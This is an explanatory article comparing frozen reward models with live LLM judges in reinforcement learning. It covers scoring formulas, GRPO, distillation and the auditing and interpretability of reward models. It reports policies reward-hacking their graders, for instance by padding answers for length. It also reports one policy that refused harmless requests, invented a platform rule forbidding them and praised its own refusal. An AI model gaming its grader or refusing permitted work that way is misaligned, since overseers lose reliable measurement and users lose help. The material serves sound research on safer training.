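# Frozen reward models and live judges: which safety properties each one gives

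## Reward models, judges and how they train a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to language models after pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The model in training is usually called the policy. The grader, which supplies the scores, can be a rule, such as a check that a program passes its tests, or another neural network.

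A round of training begins with a prompt drawn from a large set. The policy usually writes several answers, which differ because a language model picks its words at random from a probability distribution. The grader gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward. An update then slightly shifts the policy's weights (the billions of numerical parameters that determine its output) to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less so. The updated policy gets the next prompt, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of rounds. This process doesn't require example answers. The policy learns what people want only through the grader, so it also learns the grader's mistakes.

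A rule can often grade arithmetic or programming, but no rule can determine whether a letter of condolence is tactful, so developers use neural graders for such tasks. A reward model is a separate network, usually trained on comparisons between answers, that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. A judge is a general language model given written instructions to grade. A developer can train a reward model once and then freeze it, keeping the same weights and settings from the first training update to the last. A developer can also query a judge for every score during training, which makes it a live judge. The frozen reward model may be safer because people can examine it, rely on it to stay the same and test it before use, but this depends a good deal on how each grader produces its score.

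### Building a reward model from comparisons

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one. The recipe assumes that every answer has a hidden strength, r, and that the annotators' choices are a noisy reflection of it. The Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, turns two strengths into a probability:

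P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 1 / 1.22 ≈ 0.82, so the scores imply that an annotator would choose A about 82% of the time. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, since only the difference enters the formula. A reward of 2.0 therefore has meaning only in comparison with another reward.

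To build the scorer, developers usually start from an existing language model and add a small layer that takes the model's internal state at the end of the answer and outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the network to give the annotators' choices the highest possible probability. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.20 if the annotator chose A and about 1.70 if the annotator chose B, so a confident wrong prediction changes the weights much more than a confident right one. Lambert notes that developers commonly make just one pass through the comparisons to avoid overfitting.

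### Getting a reward out of a judge

A judge produces text, and the training loop needs a number. One solution comes from Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, who worked at Google. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and in the variant they call direct RLAIF a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10. The method does not simply take the grade that the judge would write down. It reads the probability that the judge assigns to each of the ten grades and computes the weighted sum:

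score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to grade 7, 0.3 to grade 8 and 0.2 to grade 9, the score is 3.5 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 7.7. A final step rescales the score to between −1 and 1, which turns 7.7 into about 0.49 if the rescaling is linear. Weighting the grades by probability preserves information that a single grade would lose. If another answer gets 0.6 on grade 7 and 0.4 on grade 6, its most probable grade is also 7, but its score is 6.6, so the two answers receive different rewards. The developer needs access to the judge's probabilities as well as its text to use this method.

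Other set-ups ask the judge to compare two answers. The order of the answers can sway the verdict, and Lee and colleagues found this bias especially common in smaller models. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the order reversed the second time. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) does this and discards any pair on which the two verdicts cancel out. The judge can also compare an answer with a fixed reference answer. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes a model from the e-commerce company Shopee, an answer earns 1 if the judge finds it at least as good as the reference and 0 otherwise.

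Developers can also give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese developer StepFun, describes a judge that grades research reports by marking criteria as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. A judge may write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, or give the verdict immediately.

### From scores to an update

Many recent training runs convert rewards into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the method compares each answer with the rest of its group. *ArrowGEV* (2026), a paper on video understanding, gives the formula in its plain form:

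advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four answers receive rewards of 8, 6, 5 and 5, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are roughly 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The update makes the first answer more probable and the last two less probable, while the second contributes nothing to it. Another term in the objective penalises the policy for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

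Because of the division, doubling all the rewards in a group does not affect training. Adding a constant to them has no effect either. Raychev and colleagues used GRPO to train some of their judges and included a bonus for verdicts that stayed correct in both orders. Within each group, the bonus multiplied every correct verdict's reward by the same factor, so it cancelled out apart from a tiny numerical term. They do not attribute any of the improvement to it.

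The same arithmetic also magnifies small differences. Rewards of 7.72, 7.70, 7.69 and 7.69 yield exactly the same advantages as the group above, although the best answer now leads by only 0.02 points. When answers are otherwise about equal, a grader's bias can therefore push on the policy at full strength, even if it is too small for a person to notice when reading individual scores. If all the rewards in a group are identical, there is no push. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, gives a formula for training on agent tasks that subtracts the group mean but does not divide, so a small difference in reward remains a small push.

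### Reward hacking

Suppose the annotators for a summary reward model tended to choose the more thorough of two texts. Thorough texts are often longer, so the model learns to score longer texts slightly higher. During training, the longer sampled summaries score above their group's mean, and the update makes summaries like them more likely. After enough rounds, the policy pads every summary with repetition, which raises its rewards but makes the summaries worse. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the grader's score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It requires only a flaw in the grader and an update rule that follows the score, not any intention by the policy.

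A mild case of this appears in *QUBRIC* (2026), a study of training with rubrics. When the researchers switched the judge to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, it gave higher rewards to longer answers, and a larger share of the trained model's outputs reached the maximum length. Developers now plan for this bias. StepFun has its judge penalize length, and NVIDIA, in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), adjusts rewards for length and adds a bonus for concise answers of sufficient quality.

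Those fixes were possible because length is easy to count. In general, a developer who watches only the reward cannot distinguish hacking from progress, because the reward rises in both cases. Telling them apart requires a gold standard, which is a trusted measure of quality kept out of training so that the policy cannot learn to exploit it. Human raters can serve as the gold standard, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a stronger model instead.

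For creative writing, Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the higher-voted story in each pair as the better one, and froze it as their gold standard. They then trained smaller judges to reproduce its preferences on other stories, and used those judges to train policies by online DPO, a method that makes the preferred answer in each freshly sampled pair more probable relative to the other. The gold model never supplied rewards to the policies, but it rated them during training on an Elo scale like the one used for chess players. One policy, trained by a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before its verdict, rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. The gold model is itself an imperfect standard. It agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, and people wrote those stories, so the figure may not hold for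 stories written by policies at the end of training.

### Benchmark accuracy and effect in training

A grader's accuracy on pairs of answers with known labels is the obvious basis for choosing it, but a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, yet judges that answered at once trained the better policies, by peak gold rating, in seven of eight matched settings. Making a judge more accurate through extra training did not reliably produce better policies either. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy on the test set from 60.0% to 83.2%, but at step 460 the policy trained by the original judge had a gold rating of 542, compared with 501 for the policy trained by the improved judge. The improved judge's policy had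 reached a higher peak before then, so a developer who stopped early would have done better with that judge, but only by using the gold ratings could the developer know when to stop.

One explanation is that the test set contained stories written by people, while the judge in training grades the current policy's output, which changes with each update. A grader's error on a kind of answer that the policy can reliably produce also does more damage than a larger number of scattered errors.

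The ranking of the two kinds of judge is less certain than the gap itself. The researchers trained the reasoning judges and the immediate judges differently, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The gold model was also an immediate judge from the same model family, which may have biased its ratings in favour of immediate judges, and a limited follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive. QUBRIC provides separate support for the broader point. With the rubrics held fixed, a judge of 32 billion parameters trained a policy about as well as one of 235 billion and as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

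### Which graders developers use

Reward models for language models were first trained on human comparisons. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Bai and colleagues introduced AI feedback in 2022, training a reward model on people's labels for helpfulness and a language model's labels for harmlessness. Lee and colleagues then compared human and AI labels directly. Human raters preferred the summaries of a policy trained on AI labels to those of a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, against 73% for a policy trained on human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Their direct variant removed the reward model, partly because a reward model can become less reliable as the policy's answers drift away from those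 the reward model was trained on.

In January 2025 DeepSeek built the reasoning model R1-Zero without a neural reward model. It applied GRPO to its DeepSeek-V3 base model, with rewards only from rules that checked accuracy and format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the stated reason, which was that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training. This approach is limited to tasks where rules can check the output.

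For everything else, the technical reports since late 2025 mostly describe judges, which they call "generative reward models". The term covers both general models used as they are and models trained further to judge. NVIDIA, in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), trained a 235-billion-parameter model to judge, citing earlier findings that such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry reward models and so lower the risk of reward hacking. Its Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses a judge built on the same model, which reasons about two answers, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. StepFun uses rules for logic and code, model-based checkers for science and mathematics, and a judge that compares answers for tasks where nothing can be verified.

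Zhipu AI's GLM-5 combines rules, outcome reward models (trained scorers that rate a finished answer) and judges. Its developers describe the trained scorers as efficient and low in variance but easier to hack, and the judges as harder to hack but noisier. This is their rationale for the mixture, not an experimental result. All these accounts come from NVIDIA and Asian developers, and they don't cover what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use.

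Two of the reports also show that a grader called a "judge" may be frozen or may change during training. Shopee trained its judge on a fixed set of preferences and froze it before training the policy. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), replaced scalar reward models with grading by the policy itself, guided by rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves both the policy's answers and its judging, so the grader changes as training proceeds.

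## Four differences between a frozen reward model and a live judge

A frozen reward model and a live judge can differ in four ways: whether the grader changes during training, whether it is a separate model from the policy, whether it outputs a bare number or text, and whether the developer holds its weights or queries a service that someone else can alter. "Frozen reward model" usually means an unchanging, separate network that outputs one number and whose weights the developer holds. "Live judge" is a much less specific term, since the grader may or may not change during training.

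Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small policy on mathematics problems against seven open-weight judges. The judge shared a graphics processor with the policy and graded 256 new answers at each of a run's 300 steps. It kept the prompt and settings that the researchers had used to test it before training. These judges were therefore both live and frozen. Classic reward models are also live in this sense, because they score answers that the policy writes during training.

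### Change and independence

The usual reason for freezing a grader is stability. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on language models for chemistry, keeps its judge frozen because a shifting reward makes it unclear which behaviour earned the score and can stop the policy from settling. Freezing also means that any improvement must come from the policy. Yuan, Pang and colleagues object in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) that a frozen reward model cannot improve while the policy does. *Cooper* (2025) therefore updates the reward model alongside the policy, using a rule to pick a correct answer and another language model to write a worse one for contrast.

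Periodic retraining falls between a frozen reward model and a live judge. Lee and colleagues describe a version in which developers occasionally train a new reward model on the latest policy's answers. The reward model is frozen during each round and replaced in the next, so an examination of it applies only to that round.

A grader's standard can also change while its weights stay the same. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), a judge scores answers against rubrics, and training updates both the policy and the model that writes the rubrics. As the rubrics change, so does the standard the judge applies. Keeping that standard fixed requires freezing the judge's instructions as well as its weights.

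Independence from the policy is a separate matter. In one experiment on helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues used the same model checkpoint as the judge and the starting policy. People preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's 66% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) has a similar baseline, in which the judge is a frozen copy of the policy's base model. The policy starts to differ from such a copy at the first update, but the two begin with the same knowledge and probably many of the same mistakes.

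A policy that grades itself with its current weights is a different case, and the mathematics of the update shows why. Write θ for the policy's weights, π(y) for the probability of an answer y, and r(y) for its reward. Training tries to raise the average reward, J = Σ π(y) r(y). If both factors depend on θ, the product rule gives

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇r(y)

The usual update contains only the first sum. *REAL* (2026) states the assumption behind this, that the reward does not depend on the policy's parameters, so ∇r(y) = 0. The assumption holds for a frozen copy and for a reward model trained alongside the policy, which has its own weights, although its scores change from one step to the next. It is false for self-grading. The update doesn't directly push the weights towards generous grading, because it leaves out the second sum, but every change to the policy also changes the grader.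 *SPARK* (2025) treats this coupling as an advantage, arguing that better judging and better reasoning reinforce each other in a single model.

### Output and control

Many judges give no reasons for their scores. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) ask a general language model whether a trivia answer is correct and use only the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as its first word. The developer gets just a number, much as from a reward model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained some judges to score immediately and others to reason in writing first, all from the same family of models. One of the reasoning judges wrote about 980 tokens (word fragments) on average before its score.

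Reward models can also output more than one number. The LessWrong post *do reward models encode what their labels claim* examines ArmoRM, a reward model that computes 19 labelled components, such as honesty and safety, and combines them into a final score. A reward model's preferences can also be written as text. OpenAI describes a method, ARGO, that trains a model to write rubrics and rewards each rubric according to how closely a judge using it agrees with an existing reward model.

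A developer can verify more about a model if it controls the weights. It can then store a copy, read the network's internal states and see the probability of every possible output. A commercial provider may offer little of this access and can replace the model without changing its name. Liu and colleagues chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over Google's Gemini 2.5 as the judge for their final benchmark because its clearer versioning made results more reproducible. A dated version name lowers the risk of an unnoticed change, but the developer still has to trust the provider to keep the model the same.

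The table classifies six common arrangements by these differences. Classic RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) uses a frozen reward model trained on people's comparisons.

| Arrangement | Changes during training? | Different model from the policy? | Output | Who controls the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic RLHF | No | Yes | Number | Developer |
| Periodically retrained reward model | Between rounds | Yes | Number | Developer |
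| Open-weight judge held fixed | No | Yes, though it may be a copy of the starting policy | Text, or a number read from its probabilities | Developer |
| Judge behind a commercial interface | Developer cannot confirm | Usually | Text, sometimes with probabilities | Provider |
| Policy that grades itself | Yes | No | Usually text | Developer |
| Reward model trained alongside the policy | Yes | Yes | Number | Developer |

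These four differences can occur in any combination, except that a policy that grades itself with its current weights cannot be frozen while it learns. A frozen open-weight judge differs from the classic reward model only in its output, and sometimes doesn't differ at all. A reward model trained alongside the policy has the classic form but lacks the stability that people usually have in mind when they recommend reward models.

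### The argument for the frozen reward model

The case for preferring a frozen reward model rests on four premises:

1. Developers can examine a fixed grader before they use it.
2. The grader they examine is the one that training will use.
3. The examination finds the flaws that training would exploit.
4. A live judge fails at least one of these conditions.

How well a grader can be examined before use depends mostly on who holds its weights, and partly on the form of its output. Anyone with access can submit test answers, even to a commercial judge, but looking inside requires the weights. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) does both with a frozen reward model. It trains one policy, the Hacker, to find answers that score higher than they should, and a second network, the Auditor, to recognise them from the reward model's internal representations.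 The same procedure could also be used on an open-weight judge, and a judge that writes out its reasoning gives the examiner more to read. Examining a grader would be of little use if examiners with full access regularly missed flaws that researchers had planted, or if a component labelled "safety" measured something else. The post on ArmoRM calls the second danger "interpretability theater". Later sections cover what internals and written reasons reveal in practice.

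Whether training uses the grader that the developer examined depends on whether the grader changes during training and who controls its weights. The developer can test for changes by scoring a stored set of answers before, during and after a run and looking for shifts larger than the grader's ordinary random variation. Such shifts would show that the grader had not stayed the same. Lyu and colleagues took care to rule them out, even fixing which part of each answer the judge saw: the final boxed result or, if there was none, the last 1,000 characters.

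A setting outside the network can matter as much as the weights. Yue and Vance trained policies to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. One of the graders, a judge built on the model Qwen3.5-9B, accepted an answer when its probability of "Yes" exceeded a threshold. At the default threshold of 0.5, the trained policy still answered every question about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, whose answer it had known before training. When the researchers raised the threshold until the judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained policy's answers, the trained policy refused 98% of those questions. The judge's weights were the same in both cases, so auditing it at one threshold would have revealed little about the effects of training with it at the other.

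Finding the flaws that training would exploit is the hardest condition to meet, and none of the four differences ensures it. A flaw does harm only if the policy produces answers that trigger it, so the examiner has to study both the policy and the grader. In 12 of Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the policy learned to exploit the judge. The kind of bad answer that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of those runs. Multiplying each kind's acceptance rate by how often the starting policy produced it, then taking the highest result, correctly identified the first kind exploited in all 12.

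The four differences still matter to some extent. Freezing keeps the measured flaws in place, and a judge copied from the starting policy may be especially likely to accept the mistakes that the policy tends to make. Reward models have a comparable weakness. *ARES*, a paper on red-teaming (deliberately searching for inputs that a grader scores wrongly), warns that their training data can leave them with blind spots for particular categories of harmful content. Test cases drawn from the same data would probably miss the same categories. If the policy exploits a flaw that the examination missed or ranked as unimportant, that run is evidence against the premise.

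The claim that every live judge fails at least one of the other conditions is the weakest part of the argument. It relies on reading "live" as "changing" or "rented", and a single live judge that met those conditions would refute it. Lyu and colleagues' judges come close. The researchers could examine them, kept them fixed and predicted the first flaw that would be exploited. They tested only one policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, and 14 known kinds of bad answer, which they had made more common by fine-tuning the policy on them. But these limits concern how well an examination finds flaws, and would apply equally to a reward model tested in the same way.

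It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a grader should remain the one the developer examined. A policy that grades itself changes during training, as does a reward model trained alongside it, and a commercial judge without a fixed version may change too. The claim therefore favours fixed graders in the developer's possession, whether or not they are reward models.

### Copying a judge into a reward model

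Suppose a developer has a judge compare many pairs of answers, trains a reward model to reproduce the judge's choices, and then freezes it. Training one model to imitate another is called distillation. This reward model has every feature of the classic kind, but all its preferences came from a judge. It is therefore a good test of how much converting a judge into a frozen reward model contributes to safety.

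Lee and colleagues compared the two on summarization. One policy learned from a reward model distilled from a small judge, and the other from the same judge queried live. Human raters preferred the first policy to a baseline without reinforcement learning 68% of the time, and the second 74% of the time. When raters compared the two policies directly, they chose the live judge's policy 60% of the time. Neither grader changed during training, so freezing cannot explain the gap. Lee and colleagues suggest two causes, information lost in distillation and staleness, which is their name for the effect of the policy's drift on a reward model. The experiment does not separate them. Information loss is plausible, since a reward model trained only on verdicts learns little beyond which answer won. *RM-Distiller* (2026) criticises the common practice of using a language model only to pick winners, and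 reports better reward models when the judge also supplies scores and improved versions of the answers.

Distillation can faithfully copy a judge's flaws. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that training on AI feedback passes on the supervising model's blind spots, and Yue and Vance's experiments show this happening. They recorded a strict judge's verdicts on the untrained policy's answers, then trained on those verdicts without querying the judge again. The policy refused to answer questions about 82% of the former-state capitals it had known, exactly as it did when the judge graded live. Recorded verdicts copy the judge more exactly than a distilled reward model does, because they add no errors of their own. Yue and Vance used short factual questions, and did not establish whether such blind spots spread the same way in open-ended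 writing.

A trained copy can also add new flaws. Liu and colleagues had a large open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, score about 164,000 examples, then trained smaller judges to reproduce the scores. Some of these judges learned to output only a score, which effectively made them reward models. Policies trained with them earned nearly the maximum reward, while the original judge's ratings of those policies rose and then fell. The policies had found errors in the smaller judges that the original did not make.

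Smaller judges that also learned to imitate the original's reasoning had a different effect. A policy trained with one of them produced worthless answers that the original rated highly. The policy refused harmless requests, invented a platform rule that forbade them, and added a note praising its own refusal. GPT-4.1 also rated such answers highly, so the weakness may be common among language models. Yet when Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without showing them the original's reasoning, policies trained with those judges did not fool the original. This suggests that the smaller judges acquired the weakness by imitating the original's reasoning.

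A developer could not have predicted from a copy's overall agreement with the original judge whether a policy would exploit the copy's errors or the original's. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a score-only copy with 14 billion parameters reached 87.8, and policies trained with it exploited the copy's errors. A reasoning copy with 4 billion parameters reached 85.9, and the policy trained with it exploited the original judge's errors.

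The benefit of distillation depends on the original judge. If the judge was a commercial service, distillation replaces a grader that the provider can alter with one that the developer can store, inspect and test. This gives the developer more control, even if the reward model inherits every blind spot. If the judge was an open-weight model with fixed settings, the developer already had this control, and the remaining benefit is mostly lower cost. The judge has to label its examples only once, so the developer can afford a much larger judge than if it had to grade every answer in training.

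A frozen copy is also convenient to repair. Yue and Vance took a list of one judge's rejections and changed only its verdicts on 12 of the 750 training questions, each about a former state. When all 12 correct answers were rejected, the policy refused questions on 97% of the former-state capitals it had known, none of which appeared in training. When all 12 were accepted, it refused 31%. But developers can find such verdicts just as well with a judge that will later grade live. Yue and Vance advise running the judge on the untrained policy's most consistent answers before training and counting its rejections by type of question.

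## What inspection of a fixed reward model reveals

A reward model that outputs one number is easy to examine because researchers can submit any set of answers and see which ones score highest and lowest. They have run hundreds of thousands of these trials on open reward models, including several near the top of public leaderboards. They have also altered the models' internal states to see how the scores change.

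### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten open reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and submitted every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, rather than a sample. The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and nine of them were in the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens and those built on Google's Gemma 2 about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and scraps of computer code.

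One developer had built reward models on both Gemma and Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words like "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first. The lowest-scoring entries differed even more. The Gemma-based model's were words for violence, slurs and profanities, while the Llama-based model's were mostly fragments of code.

Both models also gave very low scores to words for groups of people. "Homosexuals" ranked second to last in the Llama-based model's vocabulary, and "blacks" was among the lowest few dozen tokens in the Gemma-based one. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mainly in the rejected answers of the training data, so the models learned to score the words themselves low. They could not confirm this because developers document their training data poorly.

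To compare the models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between two things taken from Wikipedia. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices, which placed "Black people" about 203rd of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The site's users are not a representative sample, and they see pictures that the models do not, but these differences probably don't explain a gap that large.

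The models' rankings also differed from one another. On average, a model ordered a random pair of items the same way as the website's users about 65% of the time, and the same way as another model about 78% of the time (rank correlations of 0.29 and 0.55). Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first, another ranked "Sports bra" first, and ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 labelled components, ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. An audit of one leading reward model is therefore weak evidence about another.

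Many tokens scored badly both when the question asked for the best thing ever and when it asked for the worst, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. If scores measured how well a token answered the question, the second ranking should be roughly the reverse of the first. Scores in nine of the ten models separated positive tokens from one another more sharply than negative ones when the question was about the best thing, and five models showed the opposite pattern when it was about the worst. Christian and colleagues point out that annotators are normally asked to choose the better answer, never the worse one, which may make reward models worst at telling bad answers apart, where the distinction matters most for safety training. They did not test this by training a reward model on data from annotators asked to choose the worse answer.

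The search can cover every answer only because the answers are one token long. A computer that scores 1,000 answers a second would get through all 128,000 one-token answers in about two minutes. The two-token answers, of which there are about 16 billion, would take six months, and the three-token answers would take more than 60,000 years.

For longer answers, the researchers adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method originally designed to find text that breaks a language model's safety training. It starts from a filler string and uses the gradient of the score, which requires the weights, to estimate which token swaps would raise or lower the score most. It then tests the promising swaps, keeps the best and repeats. This finds extreme answers but cannot prove that they are the most extreme. "Jews" appeared in very low-scoring answers both to the question about the greatest thing and to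 the one about the worst. The highest-scoring long answers were mostly ungrammatical mixtures of praise and formatting marks, which a policy that starts out writing fluent text may never produce.

### Values inherited from pretraining

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" came from two reward models that one developer had trained on the same comparisons, which suggested that the difference came from the underlying language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues followed this up in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (January 2026), using the same ten reward models and 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used a list of 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual achievement ("success", "freedom", "ability"), and communion covers relationships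 ("love", "family", "friendship").

On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the two groups' averages were about four-tenths of a standard deviation apart. This effect is moderate across the whole list, but it was clear at the top, where it would affect a policy most. In Gemma-based models, the ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words. In Llama-based models, they included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

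The researchers then looked for the same split in language models that had never served as reward models. They recorded the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to each of 82 nouns from the list as an answer to the questions. The split appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the earlier pretrained-only versions.

They also found a way to treat the difference between two language models as a reward model. When training includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy, the best achievable policy has a known form:

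π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β × log(π_new(y)/π_old(y)) plus a constant. Any two language models therefore define a reward, namely the one that would turn the first into the second. In practice the raw ratio is dominated by junk. A token with a probability of one in a trillion under one model and one in a billion under the other has a log ratio of 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the ratio by the token's average probability:

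score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

If Gemma gives a word a probability of p = 0.1 and Llama gives it q = 0.6, the score is 0.35 × 1.79 ≈ 0.63. The junk token gets about 0.000000003. Of the more than 85,000 tokens the two models share, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, above only a formatting mark. The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every one.

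Finally, they trained their own reward models from both starting points, with the same comparisons and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the beginning and narrowed over roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Training on more data reduced the gap, but it took about 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove it. Even with that much data, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two. A pair of reward models from other developers kept a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method deliberately preserved some of the language model's original abilities and may have preserved its values too.

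A developer who checks only the preference data would miss all of this. The choice between "love" and "freedom" may matter little, but the experiment covered only one pair of values, which happened to have a good word list. Other inherited differences could matter more.

### Reading a reward model's internal features

Between the answer and the score, a reward model represents the text at each layer as a list of a few thousand numbers. Individual numbers are hard to interpret, because each takes part in representing many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, in the hope that each remaining entry stands for one recognisable thing. It works as follows:

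1. The researcher runs the reward model on many texts and records the list of numbers, x, at a chosen layer.
2. An encoder converts x into a longer list, z = TopK(W(x − b)), where W is a learned matrix and b a learned offset. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero.
3. A decoder tries to recover the original from the few entries left: x̂ = Vz + b, where V is a second learned matrix.
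4. Training adjusts W, V and b to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² as small as possible.
5. For each entry of z, known as a feature, the researcher collects the texts that activate it most strongly. A language model usually writes a description of what they have in common.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, applied this to reward models that they had trained on about 102,000 comparisons from safety datasets. Their autoencoder had 16,384 features. To find the ones connected with safety, they added up each feature's activation on the chosen answers (h⁺) and on the rejected answers (h⁻), and computed

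s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average total activation of a feature. The constant stops rare features from dominating. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores only 0.02. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the top features for relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and the 32 features with a rating of 5 made the final list.

The top-ranked feature scored 0.59. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But a positive score means the feature was more active on the answers annotators had *chosen*. It probably responds to any discussion of such material, including answers that condemn it. If so, GPT-4o identified the topic correctly but misdescribed the stance toward it.

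Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to rank the training comparisons, changed or removed some, and trained new reward models. Reversing the labels on the 5% of comparisons that most strongly favoured safe answers cut the smaller model's accuracy on safety questions from 92% to 72%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at about 90%. Reversing 5% at random had almost no effect on safety. Removing the 4% that ranked lowest raised the larger model's safety accuracy from 94.9% to 96.5%. The features clearly identify the comparisons from which a reward model learns safety, but the experiment is weaker evidence about how the original reward model scores answers, because the researchers changed the data and not the features inside the model.

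Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made the connection between features and score exact by building it into a new reward model, SARM. They inserted an autoencoder at the middle layer of a Llama model, discarded the later layers and computed the reward directly from the features:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

An examiner can break any SARM reward down into contributions from individual features. A feature labelled as harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.00088, and one labelled as ethical considerations has a weight of +0.00071. When the researchers multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, the scores of safe answers to safety questions rose and other scores barely changed. The design didn't reduce accuracy. A version with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, while a strong conventional reward model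 with 7.5 billion parameters scored 71.8.

The feature labels are inexact, even though the arithmetic is exact. One of the texts that activated the "ethical considerations" feature was a stock closing line inviting the user to ask further questions. A policy that learned to end every answer this way could get the bonus without considering ethics, and an examiner who read only the label would not anticipate this. The post on ArmoRM calls this danger interpretability theater. The remedy is to test what changes a feature's activation as well as read its description.

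Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, ran such a test on existing reward models. They generated 500 pairs of answers with identical words, one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type and the other in plain text. They picked the ten features whose activation rose most strongly and consistently with formatting, and set them to zero while the reward model scored new answers. In the hard part of the test, where the wrong answer had the better formatting, average accuracy across six reward models rose from 46% to 54%. Where the right answer had the better formatting, accuracy fell by 5.1 points, because the models lost a helpful cue. Where the formatting was equal, it fell by 1 point.

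Formatting was therefore a cause of the errors, and the researchers found it and switched it off without retraining. But guessing would score 50% on the hard questions, so most of the difficulty remained.

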